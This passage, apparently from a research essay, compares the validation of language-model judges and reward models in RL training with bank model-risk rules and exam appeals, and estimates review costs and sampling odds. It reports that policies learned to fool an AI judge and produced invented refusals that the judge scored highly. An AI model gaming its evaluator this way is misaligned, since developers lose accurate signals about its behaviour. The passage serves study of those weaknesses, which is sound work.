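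Xu and colleagues also trained policies, and referral improved these only slightly. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, a policy trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons. Referring the most unfamiliar 18% of pairs raised that to 29.8%, while referring about as many at random gave 28.5%. Differences of a point or so could easily be due to chance. Arena-Hard also relies on an AI judge, and Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool a later version of it.

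### Records and revalidation

Regulation B and the bank regulators' SR 26-2 call for continued checks on models in use. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose a record for language-model judges, with 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final setup and the evaluation of the judge itself.

Many of the questions would suit a bank's validator, such as what the criteria miss, whether the test cases included difficult ones, and how the developers checked that the scores are valid. Others are about which prompts and models the developers tried and why they stopped. Someone who tries twenty prompts and reports the best result will overstate the judge's accuracy. Meehl wanted formulas tested on new cases to avoid the same problem.

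The cards are weaker on upkeep and independence. Only question 42 covers plans for maintaining or retiring the judge, and it applies only to continuing evaluations. The people who use the judge also answer the questions, whereas SR 26-2 calls for independent reviewers. Chehbouni and colleagues drew the questions from earlier research rather than from a trial, so there is no evidence yet that completing the cards leads to better judges, let alone better policies.

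### Second markers and appeals

None of the training runs described here had people mark responses a second time or hear appeals. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators but leave this for future work. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend human review when judges disagree but don't test it either. OpenAI's InstructGPT method comes closer because it allows repeated rounds of human comparisons, but these improve the next reward model and don't correct a score that has already shaped the policy.

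The workload alone doesn't rule out second marking by people. In the training run that referred 18% of pairs, the reward model sent 21,363 comparisons to DeepSeek-R1. At two minutes each, human review would take about 710 hours, or about 18 hours for each of forty contractors. The delay would be harder to accept, because training would have to wait for the verdicts.

A random check could be much smaller. If 1% of a policy's responses exploit the evaluator, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Liu and colleagues noticed the invented refusals after reading 100 responses. Referral based on doubt might have missed them, because the judge gave them high scores. To catch such exploits, people should also read some of the highest-scoring responses, which an examination board has less reason to check.

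An appeal is harder to copy. A developer could have people recheck a sample of low-scoring responses, but they would have to find the mistakes themselves, whereas a student who appeals can point them out.

### Repeated tests against a policy that keeps changing

The best argument for these safeguards is that learned evaluators are cheap to test. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $130 for 5,586 verdicts, or 2.3 cents each, and about $12 for all the judging in their training run. A developer can repeat a whole validation study after changing one sentence of a rubric, which no lender or examination board could do with human judges. If the model is downloadable and its settings are fixed, another team can often reproduce the result, although *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that repeated judging can still give different verdicts.

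The main argument against relying on these safeguards is that a validation sample stays the same while the policy changes. Even Rao and Callison-Burch's small run produced 12,800 scored responses (8 to each of 32 prompts at each of 50 steps), and earlier scores had shaped the policy that produced the later responses.

Suppose a flaw affects one ordinary response in 10,000. A validation sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no example of it, while a training run of 10,000 to 20,000 responses would be expected to produce one or two. That may be too few for training to reinforce, as Lyu and colleagues' control runs suggest. A longer run would give the policy more chances to produce the flaw.

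Roy and colleagues' attack test comes closest to this situation, because the attacker reads each criterion and looks for a way around it. Unlike a policy, though, their attacker doesn't learn from thousands of earlier scores. To match a lender's revalidation, a developer would have to repeat the tests during training, on the policy's latest responses. The judge's verdicts would still cost a few cents each, but people would have to supply new labels every time.
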